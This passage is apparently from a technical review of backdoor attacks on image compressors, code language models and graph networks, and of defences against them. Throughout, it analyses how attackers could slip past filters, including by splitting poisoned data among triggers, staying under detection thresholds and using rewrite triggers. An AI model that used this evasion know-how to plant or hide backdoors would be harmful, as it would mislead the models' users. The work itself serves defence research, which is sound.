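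Li and colleagues restored the trigger with region-of-interest coding, a common feature that allocates more bits to some parts of an image than to others. By giving more bits to the parts that contained the trigger, they raised FTrojan's success rate to 94.91%. They applied the same uneven coding to clean images so that the unevenness itself wouldn't become a trigger, but this seems to have worked only partly, because the attacks still succeeded between 41% and 48% of the time when they kept the uneven coding and left out the original triggers.

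In their other attack, the uneven coding alone is the trigger. The encoder preserves more detail in alternate squares of a checkerboard, and the classifier learns to associate that pattern with the target label. The attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time in the main tests, with files about 3% larger than normal. It also succeeded 99.56% of the time with JPEG 2000, a conventional format with no trained parts, so an attacker can mislead a vision model through the compressor without anyone tampering with the compressor's weights.

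## Defences that filter training data and inputs

A defender can search the training data for poisoned examples and delete them, or alter each input before prediction in the hope of destroying any trigger. Neither method changes the weights of an existing model. Searching the data helps only against data poisoning, so of the two, only altering inputs is available to someone who downloads a backdoored code model or compressor.

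### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry introduced spectral signatures for image classifiers in 2018. The method relies on the fact that a backdoored model can use different features to give a clean example and a poisoned one the same label. For example, a backdoored road-sign model labels a real speed-limit sign correctly because of the number on it, but gives a stop sign the same label because of a sticker, so its internal representations of the two signs differ.

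The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records R(x), the list of numbers that represents example x inside the model. For each label, the defender computes the average representation R̄ and finds v, the direction along which the representations vary most. Each example j with that label gets an outlier score:

score_j = ((R(x_j) − R̄) · v)²

The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model on the rest. Defenders usually delete 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples, to allow for mistakes.

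Suppose a tenth of the examples with some label contain a trigger, which shifts their representations by 5 units in a direction where clean examples have a variance of 1. A group that makes up a share ε of the examples and lies a distance d from the others adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance, which is 2.25 here. The total variance in that direction is 3.25, so it may well be the main direction. The overall average lies 0.5 units from the average of the clean examples and 4.5 from that of the poisoned ones, so typical scores are about 1 for clean examples and 21 for poisoned ones.

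Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the spectral signature method to code models in 2022 and found that it worked better with the ten main directions than with one. Later studies copied that setting and often found the defence weak. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2026), Le, Le-Cong and colleagues tested whether the settings explained the weak results. Across 28 settings, they used between one and 50 directions, took representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5, and deleted 10% or 15% of the data, since a real defender wouldn't know the poisoning rate.

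The task was to summarise Python functions, and the target output was a fixed sentence describing the function as safe. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. With 1% of the data poisoned, filtering reduced success to zero at both its usual and best settings. The table gives attack success after filtering at higher poisoning rates.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual setting | Best of 28 settings |
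|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every program | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Same in every program | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Generated from a grammar | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Generated from a grammar | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Names fitted to each program | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Names fitted to each program | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The paper reports improvements in six of nine tests, with an average reduction in attack success of 41.67 points. However, its results show a reduction in only five tests, averaging 50 points.

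A defender couldn't pick the best setting, because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger. Le and colleagues recommend a measure that is easier to compute, the share of retained examples that are clean. Its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.76, compared with 0.31 for the share of poisoned examples found. But both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so researchers can use them to compare settings, but someone with a suspect data set can't.

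The number of directions matters most when poisoned examples are scarce. At a 1% poisoning rate, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the defender used one to three directions, and 10.8% of the time with ten or more. At higher rates, the paper recommends using few directions, but the evidence is weak. At 5%, for example, the average attack success rate was 75.9% with few directions and 82.2% with many, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

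Filtering also worked less well on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. At a 1% rate, using 50 directions instead of ten reduced attack success from 25% to 12.5% for fitted names and from 100% to 50% for statements generated from a grammar. The fixed trigger still succeeded every time. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from as few as eight test programs.

One problem is that programs vary in many ways besides the trigger. The poisoned programs that the filter missed were longer and had more loops and conditions than those it caught when it used CodeBERT's representations, but were shorter and simpler when it used CodeT5's. The main directions in these representations therefore probably reflect length and complexity as well as the trigger.

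### Hiding several triggers from a spectral filter

Le and colleagues used one kind of trigger at a time, always with the same target, so their experiments don't show directly what several triggers would do. The earlier example suggests that splitting the poisoned examples among triggers would weaken the signal. If ten unrelated triggers each get an equal share of the poisoned examples, and each shifts the representations in its own direction, each direction gains a variance of at most 0.25 instead of 2.25. Ordinary differences between programs could easily be larger than that. The results at a 1% poisoning rate are consistent with this, since searching only the first few directions missed a trigger that had few examples, while a wider search usually found it.

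Giving each trigger its own target would dilute the signal further, because the method examines each label separately. In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 500 poisoned images would make up about 9% of the images with the target label if they all shared one target, but only about 1% of each class if they were split evenly among ten.

Splitting the poisoned data among several triggers could work against the attacker in two ways. Similar triggers that share a target may shift representations in the same direction, so their signals would add up. Each trigger would also have fewer examples left after filtering for the new model to learn from, though how much this matters depends on the trigger. In one test at a 5% poisoning rate, the fixed trigger appeared in only 0.17% of the retained programs but still succeeded 28.1% of the time, while fitted names appeared in 0.33% and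 never succeeded. An attacker who splits the data therefore needs triggers that a model can learn from very few examples.

### Pruning edges in graphs

On a graph, the defender can also check whether connected nodes resemble each other. Dai and colleagues removed the 10% of edges that joined the least similar nodes, measured by cosine similarity, which nearly eliminated Xi and colleagues' generated triggers. They also tried discarding the labels of the nodes on those edges, since a poisoned node has a false label as well as a trigger. On OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes, pruning reduced the success rates of the two fixed-subgraph attacks from 61.0% and 70.8% to 8.9% and 31.2%. Discarding the labels as well reduced them to 3.2% and 15.3%.

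Pruning also removes legitimate edges. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 62.2% on OGB-arxiv and from 83.1% to 79.7% on Cora, but did not lower it on Pubmed.

Pruning evaluates each edge separately, so planting more triggers shouldn't help an attacker whose trigger nodes differ noticeably from their neighbours. The attack by Dai and colleagues showed that making triggers resemble the nodes around them does help. Attackers can also avoid adding edges. SPEAR, a recent attack, changes only the features of the nodes it poisons, and it still succeeded between 95.4% and 99.6% of the time after pruning in the tests in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*.

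Published results for pruning can differ widely. DPGBA is an attack that trains its triggers to look like ordinary nodes. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports that its success rate on OGB-arxiv is 0.16% after pruning, while *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* reports 90.86%. The second paper pruned only the training graph, so any trigger added later would remain intact, which may explain much of the gap.

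### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing came from research on adversarial examples in image classifiers. The defender makes many copies of an input, changes each one at random and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. The vote can guarantee that sufficiently small changes to the input won't affect the prediction, but a trigger with dozens of nodes is too large for this guarantee. Smoothing therefore helps against such a trigger only if the random changes damage it more than the evidence for the correct label.

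Khan and colleagues tested random noise as a defence against BadImplant, their own attack on whole-graph classification, using three triggers that each had a separate target. They made 100 copies of each graph and added noise to the node features. Clean accuracy fell well before the triggers stopped working. On the MNIST graphs, the triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time on average when the noise had reduced clean accuracy from 90% to 60%. On CIFAR-10, they still succeeded around 80% of the time when clean accuracy had halved. On ENZYMES, they succeeded about 80% of the time when clean accuracy was about 35%.

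On the two Reddit datasets, the triggers succeeded about 99% of the time at every noise level. This is a weaker test, because the noise hardly affected clean accuracy either. The defence added noise to each node's only feature in these datasets, its recorded number of connections, but didn't change the connections themselves, so the trigger kept its shape.

For node classification, *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* tested a version that randomly drops half the edges in each copy. Across four data sets, this reduced the success rate of Xi and colleagues' attack from at least 92.7% to between 39% and 53%. A rate near 50% makes sense if a single edge joins the trigger to the node, because the trigger is cut off in about half of the copies and the vote is close to a tie. An attacker could respond by using more edges, such as five, at least one of which would survive in 97% of the copies. Dropping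 edges also lowered clean accuracy on Cora by five to eight points, and SPEAR still succeeded at least 83% of the time.

### PRAETORIAN

A trigger has to influence a node's prediction strongly enough to outweigh the legitimate evidence. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (May 2026) presents PRAETORIAN, a defence based on this requirement. An attacker can get this influence from a few powerful trigger nodes or from many weak ones together, and PRAETORIAN has a separate score for each case.

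For the first score, the defender trains a network to fill in a node's missing features from its surroundings. If x_i is the node's real list of features and x′_i is the reconstruction, the score is

internal score = 1 / (1 − cosine similarity of x_i and x′_i)³

A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1,000. Trigger nodes should score highly because their distinctive pattern makes each one easy to predict from the others.

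The second score measures how much a node affects its neighbours. The defender blanks out the node's features and compares the neighbours' predictions before and after:

external score = average over neighbours of [KL(before, after) + JS(before, after)]

KL and JS are two standard measures of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

The paper splits the trigger's total effect into the nodes' separate effects and their joint effects, and proves that if the total is at least Θ, at least one of the two parts must be at least Θ/2. But the proof concerns the exact values of these parts, which would take far too long to compute, and the two scores are only substitutes for them.

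The scores complement each other in practice. On OGB-arxiv, Xi and colleagues' attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when the defence used only the internal score, and DPGBA succeeded 92.7% of the time when it used only the external one. Using both scores lowered both success rates to 0%.

PRAETORIAN combines the scores and passes them along the edges to the labelled nodes, since the false labels are among them. It then ranks the labelled nodes and looks for a gap between a suspicious group and the rest. If there is no clear gap, it flags nothing. Against four standard attacks on four data sets, it reduced the average attack success rate from 85.01% to 0.55%. Clean accuracy averaged 68.8%, compared with 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs.

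Filtering accounts for only a small part of that reduction. PRAETORIAN flagged about 95% of the poisoned nodes and 91% of the trigger nodes, but when the defender deleted the flagged nodes and retrained normally, average attack success was still 66.07%. The rest of the reduction comes from unlearning, which trains the new model against the flagged examples.

The missed nodes may explain some of the remaining 66%, but *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* gives another reason. Triggers like DPGBA's imitate the surroundings of nodes in the target class, so even a model trained on a cleaned graph can respond to them. When this happens, the attack works without a backdoor, so filtering the training data can't stop it.

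Five further attacks, designed to get around PRAETORIAN, bring the total to nine. The most successful attached one-node triggers only to training nodes that already belonged to the target class. Its success rate was only 53.7% before the defence and 18.1% after it. Another attack, with noisy triggers, could exceed 80%, but only by poisoning many nodes or using very large triggers, which lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points. None of the nine was a feature-only attack like SPEAR.

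One of the five had several target labels. PRAETORIAN reduced the success rate of a version of DPGBA from 90.4% to 0.0%, and that of a version of Dai and colleagues' attack from 96.0% to 2.2%. Having several targets matters only after scoring, when PRAETORIAN groups the flagged nodes by label and treats each group as a separate attack.

The number of targets in that test is unspecified, so it is unclear how far the result extends. The defence ignores any group with fewer than five flagged nodes, to avoid false alarms. An attacker could try to stay below that limit by spreading a few poisoned nodes over many targets. Ten poisoned nodes divided among Cora's seven classes would stay below it, but might be too few to plant seven working triggers. The attack on all 40 classes of OGB-arxiv used about 20 poisoned nodes per target, well above the limit.

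### Homophily as a warning sign

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, also from May 2026, tries to catch subgraph triggers and feature triggers with the same test. It defines a node's feature-based homophily as the similarity between its own features and those of its neighbours:

H(v) = sim( x_v, average of x_u over the neighbours u of v )

In tests of subgraph attacks on OGB-arxiv, clean nodes had an average homophily of 0.83, and poisoned nodes averaged between 0.53 and 0.71. With SPEAR on the same dataset, clean nodes averaged 0.81 and poisoned nodes 0.09. On Flickr, however, SPEAR's averages were nearly equal, at 0.32 for clean nodes and 0.31 for poisoned ones.

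The paper also gives a proof that any effective attack lowers homophily, but the proof assumes that pushing a node towards the target class conflicts with the node's surroundings, which is most of what it needs to show. An attacker might avoid this conflict by choosing nodes whose neighbours already resemble the target class.

The defence, called CoGBD, trains a network to reconstruct each node's features x and its neighbours' combined features m. Its error for a node is

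e = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖m − m̂‖² + β‖x − m̂‖²

where x̂ and m̂ are the reconstructions and α and β are weights. The last term corresponds to homophily. By default, CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It cuts the edges of flagged nodes that have no label, and trains the new model to be less confident in the labels of the others, so it isn't purely a filter either.

PRAETORIAN's internal score flags nodes that are easy to reconstruct, while CoGBD flags nodes that are hard to reconstruct. Both can be right because they measure different things. A trigger node may be easy to predict from the other trigger nodes and still look nothing like the average of its neighbours. A low or high reconstruction error is not in itself a sign of poisoning.

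CoGBD kept attack success at or below 7.3% against three subgraph attacks and SPEAR on four data sets, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. On Flickr, it found all of SPEAR's poisoned nodes even though the gap in average homophily was tiny, so the other two terms in the error must also help.

The paper reports no experiment with several targets and says only that such attacks may be harder to defend against because they spread abnormal patterns over several classes. CoGBD ranks all nodes together regardless of label, so this spread might not matter much. The fixed quota of 3% could be a bigger problem, because the attack on all seven classes of Cora poisoned 100 nodes, or 3.7% of the whole network, not counting the trigger nodes.

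### Normalising programs

A defender of a code model can rewrite every program into a standard form, both in the training data and in later inputs. Uniform renaming removes triggers hidden in names, and static analysis, which examines a program without running it, finds statements that have no effect so they can be deleted. Neither step requires the defender to know what the triggers are or how many there are. Renaming should remove fifty unusual variable names as easily as one, whereas a spectral filter would have to find each of them.

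Normalisation may also make a model worse at summarising or completing code, because it can delete names and comments, which often explain what a program does.

Triggers that rewrite ordinary code are harder to remove. One of two countermeasures that Ye and colleagues tried against their own rewrites converts every program to the same style, for example by turning all equivalent loops into one form. This can work, but they consider it impractical. A defender would presumably need rules for every pattern in every language, because an attacker could use any pattern the rules don't cover.

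The other countermeasure has a large language model rewrite the code. On average, this disrupted 63.45% of rewrite triggers, compared with more than 97.03% of inserted triggers. If an attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data, the surviving triggers would leave about 1.8% of the data poisoned. That could be enough for the attack to succeed, since rewrite triggers often worked on CodeBERT with only 1% of the data poisoned. Normalising inputs as well would still help, because it would disrupt most of the attacker's later attempts to activate the backdoor.

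An attacker could also plant different kinds of trigger in the same model, such as an identifier name, an inert statement and a code rewrite. Renaming and static analysis would remove the first two but leave the third. The attacker could then use whichever kind the normaliser handles worst, so its performance against that kind limits the protection it provides.

### Filtering images before compression

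Yu and colleagues' attacks on image compressors leave no poisoned images for a data filter to find, but a defender who has the encoder can blur each image before compressing it. Blurring weakens the middle frequencies, which their triggers use, more than the broad shapes in the image.

In a test of the trigger that ruins pictures, blurring raised the PSNR of triggered images from 3.5 to 20.8 dB. The typical error per pixel fell from about 67% of the range between black and white to about 9%, which made the pictures recognisable again but still poor. Blurring also reduced the PSNR of clean images by about 2 dB, increasing their typical error by about 26%, whereas planting four backdoors in a compressor had reduced the PSNR of clean images by only 0.23 dB.

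A stronger trigger defeated the blurring. It is also more visible in the image, but many systems compress images without anyone looking at them first. In their 2024 extension, Yu and colleagues made the attack more resistant to such filters.

Blurring should weaken all the triggers in a compressor at once if they use the same band of frequencies, as they did in the four-trigger experiment. An attacker who expected blurring could strengthen them all, or design some to use lower frequencies, where blurring has less effect but people are more likely to notice the change.

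## Defences that inspect or repair a trained model

People who download a model usually have its weights and a few clean examples of their own, but not its training data. They can still test the model for signs of a backdoor, or change its weights to try to remove one. Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers and for a single trigger with a single target.

### Trigger inversion

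A backdoor makes one label unusually easy to reach. Someone would have to paint over a large part of every photograph to make a clean road-sign model label them all as speed limits, but a small sticker is enough if the model has a backdoor with that target. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses this difference to reconstruct the trigger from the model, a process known as trigger inversion.

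The defender doesn't know the target, so the search runs once for every label. For a label y, it looks for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise

average of ℓ( f( (1 − m) × x + m × p ), y ) over clean images x + λ × (sum of the values in m)

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original image there. The average loss falls as the model assigns the label y to more images, whatever they show. The other term penalises large masks, and the constant λ balances the two terms. Pixel values are continuous, so the defender can find both the mask and the pattern by gradient descent.

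The defender then compares the sizes of the masks. If s is the size for one label, its score is

|s − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

The constant puts the score roughly in units of standard deviations. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

Suppose a classifier has ten labels. Nine need masks of 80 to 115 pixels, and the tenth needs only 20. If the median mask size is 97.5 pixels and the median distance from it is 10, the tenth label scores 5.2, which makes it a likely target.

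The defender also has a likely trigger. In a method researchers call unlearning, the defender can add this trigger to clean images, label them correctly and train the model a little further, which should teach it to ignore the trigger. The recovered pattern often looks different from the attacker's, but unlearning only requires it to activate the same backdoor.

### Models in which every label is a target

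Now suppose all ten labels have backdoors and need masks of between 16 and 24 pixels. Each label is about as easy to reach as the single target was before, but the median mask size is now 20 pixels and the median distance from it is 2. Even the smallest mask scores only 1.3, so Neural Cleanse flags nothing. A defender could still notice the problem by comparing the mask sizes with those from a clean model of the same design, if one were available.

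Li and colleagues found this kind of failure when they planted ten triggers in image classifiers. When the triggers had random targets or changed each image's label to the next class, the trigger sizes that inversion found varied irregularly between labels and didn't identify the real targets. They also tested three other detectors. When the triggers shared a target, all four could usually tell backdoored models from clean ones. But their AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one, fell by nearly 50% under the next-class rule and 40% with random targets. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, so the detectors did little better than guessing under the next-class rule.

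Li and colleagues attribute the failure to every label being backdoored, but this may not be quite right for either rule. If each trigger had one randomly drawn target, some labels probably had no backdoor, because ten random draws from ten classes produce about 6.5 different classes on average. This would still spoil the comparison, since the median label would usually be a target. Under the next-class rule, no trigger sends every image to the same label, so the pattern that Neural Cleanse looks for may not exist.

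The number of targets matters more for detection than the number of triggers, because ten triggers with one target still leave one label that stands out. Having several triggers could make repair harder, since trigger inversion returns one pattern per label, and the defender might have to unlearn each pattern and search again several times.

### Rebuilding inversion for source code

Inversion is harder for code because the model reads a program as tokens (words and symbols), which can't be changed by small amounts. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted inversion to tokens in a method called EliBadCode, described in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*. Several of them also worked on the 2023 attack that raised chosen snippets in the results of code-search models.

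For each label y, EliBadCode looks for a short sequence of tokens t that minimises

average of ℓ( f(x + t), y ) over clean programs x

EliBadCode searches only for triggers hidden in the names of functions and variables, so it can discard every token that the programming language forbids in a name. CodeBERT, one of the models tested, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²³ triggers of five tokens. For Java, 15,838 tokens remain, which allows about 10²¹. Without this step, the search didn't find a usable trigger in the paper's test, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after the repair.

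EliBadCode also has to choose where in the program to put the candidate trigger. A strange name in a sensitive place can change a model's prediction even if it has nothing to do with the backdoor, and the search might return such a name instead of the real trigger. In one example, the real trigger worked at every position, while an adversarial name worked at only a few. EliBadCode therefore hides each name in turn, measures how much the model's loss changes, and puts the candidate where the change is smallest. This cut the search from 52 rounds to 25.

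The search uses greedy coordinate gradient, a method that Zou and colleagues developed to find text that makes chatbots answer harmful requests. EliBadCode starts with five random tokens and uses the gradient of the loss to pick 64 promising replacements for each. It then builds 64 candidates, each with one replacement chosen at random, keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and repeats the process 100 times. It therefore tests about 6,400 candidates for each label instead of 10²¹.

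The real trigger may be shorter than five tokens, so some of the recovered tokens may be noise. EliBadCode removes each token in turn and keeps it only if the loss changes by more than 0.15. Without this step, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 61.0%, presumably because the model also unlearned harmless tokens.

To remove the backdoor, EliBadCode then trains the model to minimise

average of ℓ(f(x), y) over clean programs − average of ℓ(f(x + t), y_t) over programs with the recovered trigger

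The defence trains the model on the attacker's objective with one sign reversed, which moves the model away from the target when the trigger is present. It updates only the last layer, because retraining the whole model on a small amount of data damaged its ordinary performance. Any neurons in the earlier layers that detect the trigger therefore stay unchanged.

### How well EliBadCode works

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 27 backdoored models, one for each combination of three attacks, three tasks and three small code models. The table gives attack success rates before and after repair for the two classification tasks, averaged over the models.

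| Trigger | Defect detection, before | After | Clone detection, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function name | 99.0% | 0.9% | 100% | 4.7% |
| Fixed addition to a name | 99.8% | 2.6% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Name fitted to each program | 95.9% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 15.1% |

Trigger names fitted to each program were the hardest to remove, presumably because there is no single sequence of tokens to recover. Training on clean data alone hardly helped, leaving attack success rates above 92% in the tests with fixed triggers, so most of the reduction came from using the recovered trigger.

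According to the abstract, defect detection lost only 0.01% of its accuracy, but the detailed results for the same attack show an average loss of about 1.2 percentage points. Even the larger loss is small compared with the benefit of removing the backdoor.

The very low attack success rates for defect detection may reflect overcorrection. Lee and colleagues found that an unpoisoned CodeBERT classifies more than half of defective programs as safe, even when they contain a trigger. A model that ignored the trigger should make about as many mistakes, but the repaired CodeBERT classified only 0.24% of triggered defective programs as safe. It seems to have learned to treat the trigger as evidence of a defect. If so, an attacker could still use the trigger, but only to get sound code rejected.

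For code search, the attacks moved chosen snippets to an average position 9% to 11% from the top of the results. After repair, the average was 24% to 26%. The paper describes the original position both as the 50% mark and as somewhere in the top half, so it is unclear how complete the repair is. If the snippets were originally spread evenly over the top half, their average position was 25%, and the repair removed the attack's effect.

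Sun and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method with triggers longer than the five tokens it searches for. After repair, a ten-token trigger succeeded only 4.8% of the time in defect detection and 9.2% in clone detection. On a one-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, the fixed function name succeeded 2.9% and 5.2% of the time. The search took about 23 to 53 minutes per model and needed at least 20 clean examples. EliBadCode raised no false alarms on six clean models, but with so few models the true rate could still be considerable.

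EliBadCode's main limitation against attacks with several triggers is that it assumes most labels are clean and that an attacker is unlikely to risk planting several backdoors in one model. The attack that put seven triggers into code models violates both assumptions, with one trigger for "defective" and another for "not defective". The usual outlier score can't single out a backdoored label when there are only two, because both are always equally far from the median. The defender has to look instead for a label whose loss is much lower than the other's, and there may be no such label if both have backdoors.

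It also can't find triggers that aren't names, such as inert statements and rewritten loops, and a model that writes programs has no short list of labels to try. KillBadCode (2025), by many of the same researchers, avoids some of these problems by cleaning the training data, but that doesn't help someone who has only the finished model.

### Removing ten triggers from an image classifier

A defender can also try to repair a model without first finding the trigger. Li and colleagues tested five such methods on CIFAR-10 models with ten triggers, giving each one 500 clean images.

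Fine-tuning trains the model further on the clean images. Fine-pruning also removes neurons that are rarely active on those images. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to give weight to the same parts of each image as the copy does. Adversarial neuron pruning disturbs the neurons in the way that most harms performance on clean images, and removes the most sensitive ones. The anti-backdoor model leaves the original weights unchanged and uses interactions between triggers to suppress the backdoor.

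The table shows mean attack success after each repair, with the range of clean accuracy under the three labelling rules in the last column.

| Repair | Shared target | Next class | Random target | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 82.5% | 88.3% | 93–94% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.9% | 70.3% | 86.3% | 91–92% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% | 83–88% |
| Attention distillation | 30.8% | 53.5% | 62.9% | 85–87% |
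| Adversarial neuron pruning | 9.7% | 67.5% | 79.1% | 85–87% |
| Anti-backdoor model | 23.7% | 49.3% | 68.1% | 89–90% |

(The paper's text gives 58.7% for the anti-backdoor model under the next-class rule. The results for the individual triggers average 48.7%, so the figure in the table is probably the right one.)

Adversarial neuron pruning was by far the best method when the triggers shared a target label, and one of the worst under the other two labelling rules. This is probably because disturbing a backdoored model's neurons tends to shift its predictions towards the target. When ten triggers share a target, the predictions all shift towards the same label and the neurons responsible are easy to identify, whereas with several targets the predictions shift towards different labels.

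Results for individual triggers differed widely from the averages. With random targets, adversarial neuron pruning reduced the success rate of the image-warping trigger from 100% to 3% but left Dynamic, the trigger that changes to suit each image, at 100%. Success rates rose for the other three triggers, from 94.6% to 98.9% for the smoothing trigger, from 55.7% to 65.5% for the BadNets checkerboard, and from 39.4% to 83.6% for Adv, the altered version of the checkerboard. Before pruning, the rates for the checkerboard and Adv added up to about 95%, a sign that the model often confused the two. Afterwards they added up to 149%, so the pruned model apparently distinguished them better. A defender who tested for only one trigger could therefore be badly misled about the others.

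These results show that having several targets makes repair harder, but without a single-trigger model for comparison, they can't show how much harder ten triggers are to remove than one. Even when the triggers shared a target, the best method lowered clean accuracy by 8.7 points, and the sinusoidal stripes still worked 42.9% of the time.

Li and colleagues also report a more hopeful result from preliminary tests that combined two methods. They first exposed the backdoor through unlearning, much as one of their detectors made the model forget its ordinary task so that the backdoor was easier to see. They then applied a removal method such as fine-tuning or adversarial neuron pruning. The attack's success rate fell to 3% or less, and clean accuracy stayed above 90%.

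If this holds up, it leaves a lower attack success rate than any single method in the table and reduces clean accuracy less than any of them except perhaps fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues report only these limits, not results for individual triggers or labelling rules. A low rate would be a modest improvement on 9.7% for a shared target, but for random targets it would solve a problem that nothing else they tried had solved.

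### Fine-pruning on images, graphs and code

BadNets, published in 2017, found neurons that responded only to the trigger. Such neurons should be inactive on clean inputs, and in 2018 Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed a defence based on this, called fine-pruning. The defender runs clean examples through the model, removes the least active neurons and fine-tunes the rest to recover any lost accuracy. The method fails if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the ordinary task.

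Pruning only partly removed the backdoors from the ten-trigger image models. Li and colleagues suggest that different triggers activate different neurons, so there is no consistent group to prune.

Khan and colleagues found that fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy more than attack success when they tested it on BadImplant, their graph-network attack with three attached subgraphs and three targets. Using 5% to 10% of each data set as clean examples, they fine-tuned the model and then pruned more and more neurons. On the MNIST graphs, the triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time on average when clean accuracy had fallen from 90% to below 40%. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded more than 80% of the time when accuracy had fallen from about 52% to 38%. On ENZYMES and the two Reddit collections, success stayed above 80% when accuracy had halved.

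These success rates are higher than the 33% average that a model could reach by giving every graph the same label, which would succeed for at most one of the three targets. The triggers were therefore still selecting different labels after the model had lost much of its ability to classify ordinary graphs. Attached triggers may be easier to recognise with the few remaining neurons because they are nearly identical in every graph.

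Li and colleagues, who designed the seven-trigger code attack, tested fine-pruning on PLBART. They removed the half of the neurons in one layer near the end of the model that were least active on clean programs, and then fine-tuned the model for each task as a victim would. In Java-to-C# translation, the insertion trigger's success rate fell only from 94.1% to 87.7%. The rate for the deletion trigger fell from 61.3% to 57.8%, and the rate for the trigger that alters an operator fell from 64.7% to 51.1%.

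The defence worked better in some other cases. In the task of repairing shorter functions, it reduced the success rate of the trigger that alters operators from 36.8% to 13.6%. For longer functions, it reduced the success rate of the insertion trigger from 92.7% to 66.3%. In clone detection, the success rate of one of the two triggers fell from 99.3% to 69.5%, while the other stayed near 99%. As with the image triggers, the same defence affected backdoors in the same model very differently.

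This test was milder than the one on graphs because it pruned a single layer by a fixed amount. Pruning more layers might have removed more of the backdoors, but the graph results suggest the model could have become useless first.

### Resetting weights

Li and colleagues also tried resetting some of PLBART's weights to random values before fine-tuning. They reset the decoder's last linear layer and the output layer, which chooses each token of the generated program. Unlike pruning, this removes everything those layers learned, whether or not it belongs to the backdoor.

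| Task | Insertion, before and after | Deletion, before and after | Altered operator, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 94.1% / 0% | 61.3% / 69.6% | 64.7% / 0% |
| C# to Java | 96.3% / 0% | 53.8% / 46.6% | 61.5% / 0% |
| Repair, shorter functions | 69.1% / 0% | 72.6% / 68.1% | 36.8% / 0% |
| Repair, longer functions | 92.7% / 0% | 73.4% / 72.8% | 62.6% / 4.5% |
| Java from text | 80.5% / 0% | not tried | 12.8% / 0% |

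Li and colleagues think insertion and operator changes depended on the final layers because the model had to produce code that wasn't in the correct program. Deleting a statement only requires leaving something out, and earlier layers may be enough for that. One model can store different backdoors in different places, so a defender who tested only the insertion trigger would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked perfectly.

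The classification triggers also survived, with success rates between 80% and 100%. The attack trains the model to give each trigger a fixed vector, and resetting the last linear layer should change that vector. But a transformer passes information around each layer as well as through it, so the trigger may still have produced a distinctive vector, which the victim's new classifier could learn to associate with one label.

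Li and colleagues report that resetting the weights reduced the share of exactly correct translations from 66.7% to 56.9% for Java to C#, and from 66.0% to 55.9% for C# to Java. However, their table of defence results is for PLBART, and the starting figures are the ones they give elsewhere for the backdoored CodeT5. PLBART started from 64.6% and 65.2%. If the figures after the reset belong to PLBART, its accuracy fell by 7.7 and 9.3 percentage points instead of about ten. If all four figures belong to CodeT5, the effect on PLBART's accuracy is unknown.

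Either way, a loss this large would remove much of the reason for using a pre-trained model. More training data might restore some of the performance, but a victim with plenty of data would have less need for someone else's model.

### Unlearning in graph networks

In *No Matter What You Do*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced GCleaner, a method for repairing graph networks that classify whole graphs. (Different researchers named Zhang introduced the fixed-subgraph attack.) Like EliBadCode, GCleaner recovers a substitute for the trigger and then trains the model to ignore that substitute. It doesn't need the original training data.

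To recover the trigger, GCleaner relies on the fact that a trigger tends to drown out everything else in the input. They measured this on models with four different backdoors. Without a trigger, the average cosine similarity between the model's outputs for different graphs was between 0.42 and 0.50. With the trigger, it was between 0.79 and 0.91. GCleaner therefore trains a small generator to make subgraphs that have the same effect, by minimising

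sum over pairs of graphs p and q of max(0, T − cosine similarity of f(p with trigger) and f(q with trigger))

where T is the similarity it aims for. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward the generator for making the outputs less alike.)

GCleaner replaces the nodes that matter least to the model's prediction with the recovered subgraph. It finds these nodes with GNNExplainer, which hides parts of a graph to see which of them the prediction depends on. The purpose is much the same as in EliBadCode, since a pattern that changes the prediction from an unimportant position is more likely to be a real trigger. After repair, attacks succeeded 2% to 7% of the time with GNNExplainer, and 15% to 31% of the time when Zhang and colleagues placed the subgraph at random.

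For the unlearning stage, GCleaner makes a copy of the backdoored model, fine-tunes it on clean graphs and then freezes it as a teacher. The original model becomes the student. If S is the student, R is the teacher, G is a clean graph and G′ is the same graph with the recovered trigger, the main part of the loss is

‖S(G′) − S(G)‖² + ‖S(G) − R(G)‖²

Minimising the difference between S(G′) and S(G) trains the student to give the same output with and without the trigger. The other term keeps the student's output on clean graphs close to the teacher's, so that the student still performs its ordinary task. A further term compares heat maps of the nodes that the student relies on in each layer, which also helps to remove the trigger's influence inside the model.

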